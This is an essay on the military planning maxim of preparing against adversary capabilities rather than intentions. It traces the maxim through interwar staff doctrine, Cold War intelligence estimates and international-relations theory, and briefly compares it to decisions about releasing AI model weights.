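# Planning against adversary capabilities rather than intentions, from Cold War doctrine to AI model release

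## The maxim and its origin in military staff work

Planning against capabilities rather than intentions is a rule of military staff work. A commander who follows it prepares for what the enemy can do, without relying on what the enemy has announced or on guesses about what it wants or is about to do. The usual reason is that a government can change its mind overnight but needs years to build a fleet. The rule is best known from the Cold War, when American analysts applied it to Soviet bombers and missiles, but French and American officers had already written it down by the 1930s, with the battles of 1870, 1914 and 1918 in mind. The question behind the rule has recently come up again over the release of AI models.

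### Terms

In this usage, a capability is a course of action an actor can physically carry out, whether or not it wants to. A fleet anchored a day's sail from a port has the capability to shell it, even if nobody aboard has thought of doing so. An intention is what the actor has decided or wishes to do, including what it would do only under certain conditions. For example, the admiral may hold sealed orders to open fire if war breaks out. Gross capability is what the actor could do unopposed, and net capability is what it could do against the opposition it would meet. The fleet might be able to land 10,000 men on an empty beach, but be able to hold the beach against the garrison for only an afternoon.

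Planning against an adversary's capabilities is easy to confuse with planning against the worst case. A worst-case estimate uses the most dangerous plausible value instead of the most likely one. If scouts' reports fit anything from eight to fourteen enemy ships, and ten is the most likely number, the worst-case estimate is fourteen. A planner who uses ten is still planning against capabilities if the plan ignores what the enemy admiral intends.

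Releasing an AI model raises the same question. A developer that publishes open weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model's parameters, and cannot recall them afterwards. It does not know who the users will be or what they will want in three years, but it can test, up to a point, how much the model would help a person of a given skill. This is roughly the position of a staff officer who can count the enemy's divisions but cannot know the enemy's intentions, and some developers have responded as the officer does, by sorting attackers into tiers.

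An attacker tier is a class of attackers grouped by skill, money, staff and access. A lone amateur with a laptop belongs in one tier and a state laboratory with a hundred chemists in another. A tier is capability-only if its definition leaves out whether its members want to cause the harm. Marginal uplift is how much a model's release raises an attacker's chance of success above what it would be with other available means. If a group would succeed two times in a hundred with textbooks and a search engine, and three times in a hundred with the model as well, the marginal uplift is one percentage point. A fleet follows one admiral's intentions, but a tier may hold a million people who have no single intention. The closest equivalent for a tier is its attempt rate, the share of those able to cause a harm who try to do so in a given period.

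### Guessing and enumerating

The fullest early argument for the rule is in Colonel Bernis's *Essai sur le renseignement à la guerre* (1934), a short French book on military intelligence with a preface by General Weygand. Bernis started from the problem that every staff has to use reports of where the enemy was yesterday to plan against where the enemy will be tomorrow. He distinguished two methods of doing this, the first of which, in his English translator's words, "guesses" while the second "enumerates". An officer using the "method of intentions" tries to identify the single manoeuvre that the enemy means to carry out, and plans against it. An officer using the "method of possibilities" takes every manoeuvre that the enemy could carry out and sorts them into a few broad hypotheses, all of which the commander then has to consider.

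Bernis's best example is the battle of Guise, in August 1914. General von Bülow's German Second Army was pursuing the French Fifth Army southwards. At 5:30 p.m. on 27 August, Bülow decided to halt for a day and wait for a neighbouring army. At 8:30 he decided to push his right wing forward instead, and at 11 to draw his left wing in towards the centre. At 9 the next morning, after an airman had reported only weak rearguards along the river Oise, he ordered an advance along the whole line. He never carried out the first two decisions, but he had reported the first to headquarters by radio. Bernis pointed out that if the French had intercepted that message, they would have known exactly what Bülow intended but would have wrongly expected him to halt.

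Bülow's guesses were no better. He first concluded that the French would defend the Oise, then that they were in full retreat. Meanwhile the French commander, Lanrezac, went through three plans, the last of which was a counter-attack to the west. On 29 August Bülow was driving to a new command post, from which he planned to direct a siege, when he saw a line of French infantry advancing through the middle of his army.

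A second example, from 1870, is about self-deception. After a fight east of Metz, the Prussian chief of staff, Moltke, decided that the French must be retreating on Verdun, because any sensible commander would do so. Prince Frederick Charles accordingly spread his army out to cut them off at the river Meuse. On 16 August one of his corps ran into a French army of more than five corps. The nearest help was about 19 kilometres away and the next nearest about 40. The prince had read cavalry reports from the day before that mentioned French troops falling back towards Metz, away from the Meuse, but he had not changed his mind. Bernis thought that a commander who is anxious to carry out his mission comes to believe that the enemy intends whatever would allow him to do so. He added that historians still doubted whether the French commander had had any intention at all.

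A commander can list the enemy's possible manoeuvres only if the list stays short. Bernis allowed him to strike off a manoeuvre only if it was physically impossible or could not affect his own plan, even if it seemed unreasonable. The Austrian general Melas would have thought it unreasonable to take an army and its wagons over the Alps by a mountain track, but Bonaparte did so in 1800. The commander then grouped the remaining manoeuvres by how they would disturb his plan. Napoleon, facing the allied armies at Olmütz in 1805, could manage with six cases, because the allies would either advance or retreat, and in each case would go straight, right or left.

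When facts were missing, Bernis reasoned from limits. If the enemy has at most fifteen large units and ten are certainly elsewhere, at most five can be here, and a plan that works against five will also work against three. This worst-case reasoning about numbers is sound for a commander who has a plan that works against five, but Bernis had less to offer a commander without one. He recommended more reconnaissance, which brings the limits closer to the truth, and granted that his method made the commander's problem harder.

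Bernis picked battles in which guessing the enemy's intentions failed and did not count those in which it succeeded. He conceded that in July 1918, when the French Fourth Army stood ready for a German offensive in Champagne, a commander who relied on intentions would have taken the same measures. But the French inferred from German stockpiles and road traffic that the Germans had become able to attack, rather than that they intended to. The army's commander told his troops only that "We may be attacked at any moment," and his order would still have been correct if no attack had come.

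### The estimate of the situation

American officers arrived at the rule in a similar way. *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a 1956 paper by Harold D. Kehm, dates the change to the years after the First World War. Until then, the US Army had taught intelligence officers to work out the enemy's mission and deduce its actions from that. The reformers thought this required too much clairvoyance. They also objected that it came close to urging an officer to guess the worst the enemy could do and stake everything on it, an objection that people who quote the maxim tend to forget. The capabilities rule therefore began as a reform against worst-case planning as well as against guessing the enemy's intentions. Kehm recalled an instructor at the Army's staff school who supported the argument with a story about a German general, von Kluck, changing his mind four times in one day. Bernis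 wrote something very similar about Bülow, Kluck's neighbour in the line, so the instructor may have mixed up the names.

The Navy's version of the maxim is in the U.S. Naval War College's *Sound Military Decision* (1936), a planning textbook that grew out of *The Estimate of the Situation*, a pamphlet the College had issued in successive revisions since 1910. The edition now in circulation dates from 1942 and has a foreword dated 30 November 1941. The College's president, Rear Admiral Kalbfus, described the changes in it as rearrangement and amplification, so the teaching is very probably the same as in 1936, though some of the wording may differ.

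An estimate of the situation is the reasoning a commander uses to get from an assigned task to a decision. Suppose the task is to bring a convoy to an island.

The commander begins with facts about both sides' forces and the theatre. The enemy has four cruisers in a port 300 nautical miles from the convoy's route, some submarines, and no troop transports. He also asks what the enemy knows. When he is unsure whether it knows something, he assumes it does if assuming otherwise would be dangerous.

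Next he lists the courses of action open to the enemy that could materially affect his task. The cruisers could attack the convoy at sea or wait for it off the island. The submarines could mine the harbour. The enemy could land troops on the island before the convoy arrives. The cruisers could also raid merchant ships in another ocean, but he leaves this out because it would not affect the convoy.

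Then he tests whether each course is feasible. At 25 knots the cruisers need twelve hours to reach the route, so they could attack at sea. He strikes off a landing because the enemy has no transports. The U.S. Naval War College told officers to keep any enemy course whose feasibility was in reasonable doubt. They were to list the likelier courses first, or the more dangerous ones first when they could not tell which were likelier.

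Last, he tests each of his own plans against each enemy course left on the list. With three possible convoy routes and three enemy courses, he has nine encounters to think through, including the counter-moves a surprised enemy might improvise in each. He chooses the route with the best results across all nine.

The College gave the same reason as Bernis for this method: probabilities and intentions change, even intentions the commander knows for certain. A captured enemy plan may be out of date by the time the commander acts on it.

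The textbook is nonetheless less strict than the maxim. Besides feasibility, the U.S. Naval War College prescribed tests of suitability, whether a course of action would serve the objective, and acceptability, whether its consequences would be bearable. Applying either test to an enemy requires some view of the enemy's aims. The College accepted this and let an officer with good evidence of those aims use it to shorten the list of enemy courses, but warned that doing so on thin evidence was dangerous. An officer without good evidence had to list every course that mattered. Bernis would not have allowed anyone to shorten the list based on the enemy's aims. The College also advised most commanders to think through their own courses of action before the enemy's. One reason was the main psychological drawback of the rule, that a commander who began with the enemy might become "unduly impressed"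 by what it could do and slip onto the defensive.

### From the battlefield to national policy

When the United States set up the CIA in 1947, the agency had no routine of its own for writing estimates, so it borrowed the one used by the armed forces. Abbot E. Smith, a historian with long experience of the work, described this borrowing in *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), an in-house CIA journal whose contributors gave their own views rather than the agency's. He liked the military idea of setting out what a foreign state can do, because that skill can be taught, while predicting what the state will do takes, among other things, "divination, and luck". He defined a capability for national purposes as a course of action that a foreign state is able to take and that would affect US security if taken.

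The first of two problems with the transfer concerned Smith's distinction between gross and net capability. A statement of gross capability leaves out anything another power might do in opposition, as in the statement that China could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. A statement of net capability takes opposition into account, as in the statement that China could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed it. A state's gross capability therefore changes only with its own strength, while its net capability also changes with its opponent's. If both sides grow stronger in proportion, their gross capabilities rise but their net capabilities stay the same.

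On a military staff, the gross list of enemy capabilities does no harm, because the commander turns it into a net judgement when he tests his own plans against it. Nobody in Washington had the job of making that net judgement. The analysts did not know American war plans, and military men objected when intelligence officers judged American counter-moves. As a result, Smith reported, no national estimate judged how Soviet forces would fare in Europe against the opposition they would probably meet. Policy-makers still needed such a judgement and sometimes made one "off the cuff".

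The second difficulty was length. An enemy division can do perhaps half a dozen things that matter to the commander facing it. A state of any size can do thousands of things that would affect the United States, too many for any document to list. The stricter military teachers forbade intelligence officers to leave out any important capability, especially on the grounds that its use was improbable. In the extreme version of this rule, the commander treats every capability as certain to be used. Smith called that version "somewhat academic" and doubted that any good commander had ever obeyed it. National estimators could not obey the rule. They left out trivial capabilities and those they judged, on one or more of three grounds, unlikely to be used.

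One reason to discount a possible action was that it would serve none of the state's objectives, or would work against them. Britain could conquer Iceland, and American interests would suffer if it did, but the conquest would serve no known British purpose in peacetime. Smith cautioned that objectives change, that states pursue several that conflict, and that the Soviets did not always act in ways that served what Western analysts took to be their aims.

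Another reason for excluding a capability was that political, moral or psychological constraints would prevent a state from using it. The United States could launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union, for example, but Smith thought that no foreseeable American government would. He was even more cautious about excluding capabilities for this reason. Few people had judged beforehand that Tito was psychologically capable of breaking with Stalin, or that the Germans were morally capable of supporting Hitler. He advised analysts to count anything a state could physically do as a capability, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible".

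The last ground for leaving a capability out of an estimate was that using it would be ruinous for the state that acted. This excluded very little, because the other two tests had already ruled out most ruinous actions, and those that remained were mostly military and too grave to omit. General war would be hazardous and perhaps disastrous for the Soviet Union, and therefore seemed highly improbable, yet any American estimate of that country would mention its ability to wage one. Smith described this as practice and gave no principle for it. A likely principle is that an unlikely attack still deserves preparation if wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than preparing needlessly.

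Analysts thus still had to judge intentions when they chose what to list, since all three grounds depend on what another government wants, what it could bring itself to do, or how it would weigh the drawbacks. A policy-maker who saw only the finished list of capabilities might not realize that analysts had already guessed at motives in drawing it up. Smith wrote that the choice of what to include "may prove to be the most crucial decision" in making an estimate. As a safeguard, he wanted analysts to give policy-makers between two and half a dozen alternatives, with reasons for thinking each more or less likely, instead of only the one they believed in. This helps only with the courses that reach the final list, not with those that an analyst rejected early and, as Smith says of most of them, almost without thinking.

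### The reply in the same issue

Kehm wrote his paper as a reply to Smith, and the journal printed the two together. He disliked the words "gross" and "net". He argued that a capability without any opposition means nothing, since an unopposed Soviet Union could do almost anything. In his view, capabilities always depend on circumstances, and military usage had always treated them as net. The texts support Smith on usage. The U.S. Naval War College defined capabilities as what a force could do unless forestalled or prevented, which is the gross sense, and considered the opposition in a later step. The two men were close on the practical point. Kehm wanted intelligence officers and planners to work together to war-game the enemy's options against American plans, which would have supplied the net judgements that Smith found lacking.

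The more important part of Kehm's reply concerns intentions. It also answers a Colonel Kirtland, who had complained of an unrealistic resistance to studying them. Kehm first corrected the popular version of the rule. Under Army doctrine, he wrote, the intelligence officer reports capabilities, and the commander decides only after considering all of them. Officers too often forgot that, where there was evidence, the intelligence officer was also supposed to say which capabilities the enemy was more likely to use. In strategic intelligence, as distinct from combat intelligence, the Army had taught officers to consider both capabilities and intentions since at least the Second World War. If that is right, the Army never taught the unqualified maxim for the questions to which Cold War officials most liked to apply it.

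Kirtland had objected that the rule always produces conservative decisions. Kehm conceded much of this but blamed the people using it. He quoted an officer, later a general, who taught his men to choose whatever gave them the best chance against the enemy's "most dangerous capability". Kehm saw this as a relapse into the old doctrine, because an officer who plans only against the most dangerous course has assumed that the enemy will take it, which is a claim about intentions. The argument is sound, since preparing only for the worst case amounts to giving one guess about the enemy's intentions a probability of one.

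Kehm found faults in the capabilities system as well. It led officers to pad their lists with remote possibilities, and it let lazy ones feel that they had done their duty by making a single forecast. Intentions had also sometimes been the better guide. Civil War generals who knew each other personally could predict one another's moves, and Japanese soldiers in the Second World War were so ready to fight to the death that their ability to do otherwise hardly mattered. These are anecdotes, chosen as freely as those of Bernis, and Kehm himself thought that officers could measure capabilities more precisely than intentions, about which they could be deceived. He proposed only that the intelligence estimate include a separate paragraph on enemy intentions, which would either set out the critical evidence or state that there was no reliable evidence. Some people wanted to count the enemy's motives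 as part of its fighting efficiency, and therefore as a capability. Kehm opposed this because it would hide what the analyst was doing. The same objection applies to the unannounced exclusions that Smith described.

### Most likely, most dangerous, and a new use of the word

American military practice has since moved towards what Kehm wanted. Under present Army and joint doctrine, the intelligence staff works out the courses of action open to the enemy, ranks them by likelihood, and develops at least two in detail: the most likely and the most dangerous. Commanders commonly build the main plan around the most likely course and keep a reserve or an alternative plan for the most dangerous. Choosing the most likely course requires a judgement of intention, while choosing the most dangerous requires a judgement of capability and of the damage that would follow. Because doctrine calls for both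 judgements, neither has to be presented as the other, and an officer who must prepare for both courses cannot easily make the error of the man Kehm quoted. However, when time is short, the staff may overlook a course that is third in likelihood and second in danger, even if it would have been easy to guard against. Bernis designed his groupings to prevent this kind of omission.

The word "capabilities" has since taken on a second meaning in defence planning. In the Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, a periodic statement of American defence strategy, the Department of Defense announced that it would move from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. It argued that it could not know which state or group it would have to fight, or where, but could foresee how an opponent was likely to fight, for instance by surprise, deception and asymmetric attack, and could build its forces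 accordingly. This resembles the old maxim, but the officers of the 1930s had an identified enemy and derived its possible actions from a count of its ships or divisions. Planners following the 2001 Review have no such enemy to count, so they imagine kinds of attack, and the "capabilities" they discuss are often those that American forces ought to have. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is closer to their position than to that of the naval commander with his convoy, because it can describe kinds of attacker but has no list of the attackers themselves.

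## When it is rational to disregard intentions

The hand-picked battles of the early manuals cannot show whether the rule holds in other fields, AI release among them. That depends on why it should work at all. The usual argument has three premises:

1. An adversary can hide its intentions, and can change them faster than a defender can build forces.
2. The defender can observe the adversary's capabilities.
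3. A defender who underestimates the threat may be defeated, while one who overestimates it only wastes money.

The defender should therefore prepare for what the adversary can do. This conclusion depends as much on the premise that defeat does more harm than needless preparation as on the premises about evidence. If both did equal harm, a defender who knew nothing about the adversary's intentions would have no reason to favour preparing.

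Intentions can change as well as be hidden. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that leaders who are content with the present order cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. New people take office, values shift, and unforeseen opportunities arise. A planner whose ships will take five years to build would therefore gain little from knowing what the other government wants today, because the ships are meant for whatever it will want when they are ready.

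The same delay also weakens the premise about capabilities. A planner building forces for five years from now needs to know what forces the adversary will have then, and these depend on what its government decides to build. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American analysts in the late 1950s were unsure about Soviet missile tests and factories, and also about whether Soviet leaders intended to make a maximum effort. In December 1957 the analysts allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when there turned out to be four. A long-range forecast of capabilities therefore includes a forecast of intentions. Bernis did not have this difficulty, because the divisions he wanted officers to count already existed.

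American estimators worked on the premise that underestimating a threat would do more harm than overestimating it. According to Garthoff, nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. Analysts sometimes decided for themselves, leaning towards the worst case they found plausible. They thought this prudent because an underestimate could bring disaster, whereas an overestimate would only waste money on "over insurance".

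### Capability times intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published a formula that defence analysts still use. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to his article on armaments and tension, where it reads:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Perceived threat is the product of estimated capability and estimated intent, so it may be wrong, and it falls to zero if either factor does. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War ended through a change in intent instead. The perceived intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Russia kept most of the weapons.

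Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so a planner who leaves intent out is in effect setting it to one and assuming that every adversary means to do everything it can. Suppose, with invented scores, that a strong, friendly neighbour rates 80 for capability and 0.01 for intent, and a weak, hostile one rates 20 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.8 for the friendly neighbour and 10 for the hostile one. With intent set to one for both, the scores are 80 and 20, and the friendly neighbour becomes the greater threat. Using a smaller positive constant for both would lower the scores but leave them in the same order.

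In practice few planners rank friends as greater threats than enemies, because they choose the adversary before they apply the maxim. The naval commander with his convoy knew whose cruisers to worry about. In peacetime someone has to decide which states to plan against, and that decision depends on an estimate of intent.

Garthoff gives an example of officials fixing the second factor. In April 1950 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but judged that even this many would not necessarily lead its leaders to attack. NSC 68, the paper that became the charter of American Cold War policy, used that figure to move the year of greatest danger to 1954 but ignored the judgement about intentions. Every military intelligence office and the State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented from that judgement, and the CIA abandoned it under pressure two months later.

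Analysts can also infer an adversary's intentions from its capabilities. Garthoff reports that estimators again tended to do this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they took the growth of Soviet offensive forces as a sign of offensive intentions. An analyst who then multiplies capability by intention to estimate the threat is counting the same forces twice.

### A worked example

Singer's formula gives a score, but a planner has to decide whether to spend money. Suppose an attack would cost a state 1,000 if it were unprepared and 300 if it were prepared, and preparation costs 10 whether or not an attack comes. Let *p* be the chance of attack.

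- Expected loss without preparation: 1,000*p*
- Expected loss with preparation: 10 + 300*p*

Preparing lowers the state's expected loss if 10 + 300*p* is less than 1,000*p*, which means *p* must exceed 10/700, or about 1.4%. At a 2% chance of attack, the state expects to lose 16 if it prepares and 20 if it does not. More generally, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent.

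The case for the maxim is strongest when experts cannot agree on the adversary's intentions but all their estimates support the same decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance of attack at 2% and another at 40%. The planner does not have to settle the argument, because preparing is worthwhile at both figures and at everything in between. Further study of intentions would be useful only if it could bring the estimate below 1.4%.

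Intentions still matter in this case, but the threshold is so low that almost any suspicion of an attack justifies preparing. If preparation cost 200 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 29%, and the planner would have to find out which expert was right. Following the maxim also increases the expected loss when an attack is very unlikely. At a 0.5% chance of attack, the state expects to lose 5 if it does nothing and 11.5 if it prepares.

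### When preparing provokes an attack

The example so far assumes that the chance of attack is 2% whether or not the state prepares. But the adversary may see the preparations, conclude that it is the target, and become readier to strike first. The state still expects to lose 20 if it does nothing. If it prepares, it expects to lose 10 plus 300 times the new chance of attack, which is more than 20 once that chance exceeds about 3.3%. At 4%, the expected loss from preparing is 22, so the state would do better not to prepare.

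Preparation can also deter an attack. If it cut the chance of attack from 2% to 1%, the expected loss would fall to 13. Preparation will probably deter an adversary that hopes for an easy conquest, but it may provoke one that fears being attacked. To know which effect to expect, the planner has to consider the adversary's intentions, in particular why it might attack.

Jervis's article is the best-known treatment of this problem, the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but noted that the Germans knew the British navy could seize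 their colonies and trade in any quarrel. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size also threatened any other state with a coast.

A 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan shows how planners can overlook the dilemma. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, leaving Britain no worse off than before except for the considerable money it had spent. The author concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

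Jervis argued that statesmen who do not understand the dilemma think arming costs only money, so they believe that adding arms is the safe choice when in doubt. This is the belief behind "over insurance". But unlike insuring a house against lightning, arming against a frightened neighbour can make the disaster more likely, in this case war. Such statesmen may also take the neighbour's alarm as proof of guilt. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Acheson said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A planner who reasons this way and provokes an adversary will conclude that the preparations had been necessary.

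Garthoff makes a similar charge against the American estimators. With rare exceptions, they treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed, and did not consider that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American policy, including policy based on their own estimates. He attributes this to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. Garthoff does not establish how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction, and some of it would surely have happened anyway. But analysts who never ask whether the other side is reacting cannot tell whether preparation leaves the chance of attack at 2% or raises it to 4%, and the decision in the example depends on which it is.

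Jervis also described the opposite mistake. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, the British tended to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but it "helped destroy Europe". A planner who worries too much about provoking an adversary may mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear.

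### Possibility and probability

Realists in international relations hold that states look after themselves because no higher authority will. Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), divided realists into those who think states respond to the mere possibility of attack and those who think states respond to its probability. He put Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer in the first group and found three reasons in their work for planning against the worst case. First, war can destroy a state completely. Second, intentions, in Mearsheimer's words, "are impossible to divine with 100 percent certainty", and may change from one day to the next. Third, a state's own defensive precautions are its only real assurance against attack.

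Brooks answered that a rational state could accept all three points and still not plan for the worst. It could weigh each outcome by its probability, as expected-utility theory recommends, and take a small risk when the gain was large enough. He suggested that a state which ignores probabilities may instead be following minimax, a rule that selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the worked example, the worst loss is 1,000 without preparation and 310 with it, so a minimax planner prepares however unlikely the attack is. It would give up anything up to 700 to prepare against an attack with a one-in-a-million chance, although preparation would reduce the expected loss by only 0.0007.

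Money spent on arms could also be put to other uses. Brooks stressed that a state's economy pays for its future forces, so a government that always puts immediate military safety first may be weaker in twenty years. A government therefore has to weigh security now against security later, and a worst-case rule applied only to the present can't guide that choice. However, Brooks was classifying theories of how states behave and left open which of them is more accurate.

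*Realists as Idealists* (Mearsheimer, 2011) replied to Charles Glaser, who had argued that rational states should usually prefer cooperation and compete with restraint. Mearsheimer denied that states can meaningfully signal their intentions, but he set this objection aside and argued for pessimism from Glaser's own premises. Glaser accepted that great powers had often behaved recklessly, as Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany did when they started wars that destroyed them. The first state to take Glaser's advice would therefore live among others that might be reckless. Such states are harder to deter because they sometimes attack when a sensible government would not, and the victim's allies may not arrive in time. Mearsheimer concluded that a state in this position would often do better to seek a large advantage in power, and should treat preventive war as a serious option.

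Preventive war goes well beyond preparing a defence. It is expensive and provocative, and Brooks noted that if states judge threats by their probability, it adds to security only when the rising power is fairly likely to use force later. Mearsheimer conceded that a state that goes on the offensive to protect itself will probably make reckless rivals feel more threatened and act more aggressively. His argument is stronger as a warning against assuming that the other side will calculate sensibly.

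The pessimists' best reply to Brooks is that a probability estimate is only as good as the evidence for it. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examined relationships that supposedly involved mutual trust, including those between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and between the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. He found that even these governments were acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. If he is right, planners don't have enough evidence to distinguish a 1% chance of attack from a 3% chance.

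Another argument for watching capabilities is that ambition may grow with strength. In a recent exchange about China, *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026), one contribution argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities. On this view, a state's restraint while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. But this argument treats capabilities as evidence about intentions, so it gives no reason to disregard intentions.

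Those who plan by probability can reply that Rosato asks for more confidence than a decision requires. A government may be unsure what its neighbour wants and still have good reason to think an attack very unlikely. His cases, as he reads them, show that uncertain governments competed, but not that competing made them safer. In his policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato acknowledges that states which arm out of uncertainty set off spirals that can lead to arms races, crises and possibly wars. Preparing can then lead to catastrophe, as can failing to prepare, and uncertainty about intentions no longer favours either. Rosato's critics include Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

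Disregarding intentions is not always the cautious choice. Yarhi-Milo has suggested that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi aims. Hitler's aims were the earliest grounds for alarm. In 1933 the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men, so an officer who only counted soldiers would have seen little to fear.

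Neither camp can offer certainty, but those who plan by probability have the stronger argument about method. When evidence about intentions is poor, preparing is justified if every plausible estimate of the probability of hostile action is above the threshold for preparing. If the plausible estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, the decision is hard.

### When the maxim follows

The maxim follows from the argument when four conditions hold together.

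**The losses are large and unequal.** An attack must do great harm to an unprepared state and much less to a prepared one. If preparation reduced the loss only from 1,000 to 950, the threshold in the example would rise from 1.4% to 20%. Vulnerability also matters, as in Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions and then stop it. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it had to react to much fainter signs.

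It is rational for a state to disregard an adversary's intentions only if preparing for what the adversary could do costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. That cost includes whatever else the state could have done with the money. A state that can easily afford a precaution against one adversary may be unable to afford it against twenty.

Disregarding an adversary's intentions is easier to justify when preparing against its capabilities does not provoke it. Jervis found that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, threatens a neighbour less than a tank division, which could be used to invade. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since it would then have less to fear.

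**Evidence about intentions must be too poor** to bring the estimated chance of attack below the threshold. States can sometimes improve this evidence. Jervis recommended inspection, and also breaking a large bargain into small steps so that each side could see whether the other had kept its word before risking more. Even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a government will not become aggressive later, but it can give warning. A state can then put off preparing if the warning would leave enough time to complete the preparations.

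## Cold War force estimates checked against what was built

The case for planning against capabilities assumes that a defender can observe them. We can test this assumption against American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces, because the US government made a new forecast almost every year and later counted the weapons. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which gave the intelligence agencies' joint judgement, with dissents in footnotes. Many were badly wrong, too high in the 1950s and too low in the 1960s, and the largest errors came mostly from guesses about what Soviet leaders would choose to build.

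The figures below are from Garthoff's history of the estimates. The intercontinental missile figures count launchers ready for use and leave out missiles in storage.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Later count | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 | About 70 at most | Analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared American priorities |
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | 150 at most, plus 50 fitted out as tankers | Poor information and a wrong guess at Soviet needs |
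| 1954–57 | About 700 medium jet bombers by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Analysts underrated Soviet concern with Europe and Asia |
| December 1957 (NIE 11-10-57) | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 | Alarm after Sputnik, thin evidence and worst-case assumptions |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles from mid-1961 | 709 in 1964 | Analysts underrated Soviet concern with Europe and Asia |
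| December 1960 (Air Force dissent) | Up to 950 intercontinental missiles by mid-1964 and 1,200 by mid-1965 | 209 | The Air Force took a pause in testing as a sign of success |
| October 1964 (NIE 11-8-64) | 400–700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Analysts assumed that Moscow would not try to match American numbers |
| October 1965 (NIE 11-8-65) | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 | Analysts assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent" |
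| October 1966 (NIE 11-8-66) | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 | Analysts assumed that Moscow would avoid provoking a larger American force |

The later counts are also American. Garthoff, for example, took his corrected medium bomber figures from later NIEs. But the gaps are too large for any plausible miscount to explain.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they estimated how many aircraft the Soviet air force would need, which they called its "requirement". The US Air Force projected a large fleet of heavy bombers that could reach the United States, and the CIA and the other agencies at first accepted its figures. These estimates led to a public outcry over a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

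CIA analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories in detail, using photographs from the U-2 spy plane and other technical intelligence, and by 1958 the gap had disappeared. The heavy bomber force barely changed in size afterwards. A 1972 CIA memorandum, which Garthoff selected to accompany his essay, lists 200 heavy bombers at the end of 1962, 200 at the end of 1968 and 195 in April 1972.

The tanker forecast went wrong in a similar way. Analysts assumed the Soviet air force would want a large fleet to refuel its bombers on the way to America, as the US Air Force would have in its place. They predicted 850 tankers, although the Soviet air force then had no experience of refuelling in flight.

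The same habit of mind made the forecasts of medium bombers and medium-range missiles too low. American analysts considered these weapons' targets in Europe and Asia "peripheral", but Soviet leaders gave them high priority because NATO and American nuclear strike forces were nearby. As late as 1963 the estimators admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for this priority. Garthoff's explanation, that the analysts were projecting American priorities onto Moscow, accounts for both overestimates and underestimates, whereas worst-case thinking can't explain an underestimate. Even if the analysts had known exactly what Soviet factories could produce, they would not have known how Soviet leaders would divide that output between weapons aimed at America and weapons aimed at Europe.

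Before 1963, analysts forecasting the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missile force repeatedly raised their count of launchers and then assumed that the Soviets had nearly finished building. In 1960 they put the Soviet requirement at 250 launchers. In June 1961 they estimated that 225 already existed and expected the force to level off at between 275 and 300. By September they expected 350 to 450, and by July 1962, with new sites still going up, 550 to 650. Their March 1963 forecast of 700 to 750 was right, but by then the Soviet Union had completed about 600 launchers and was building another 75.

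### The missile gap

From 1954 to March 1957 the NIEs forecast that the first Soviet intercontinental missiles would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", analysts changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and produced their forecast of up to 500 missiles.

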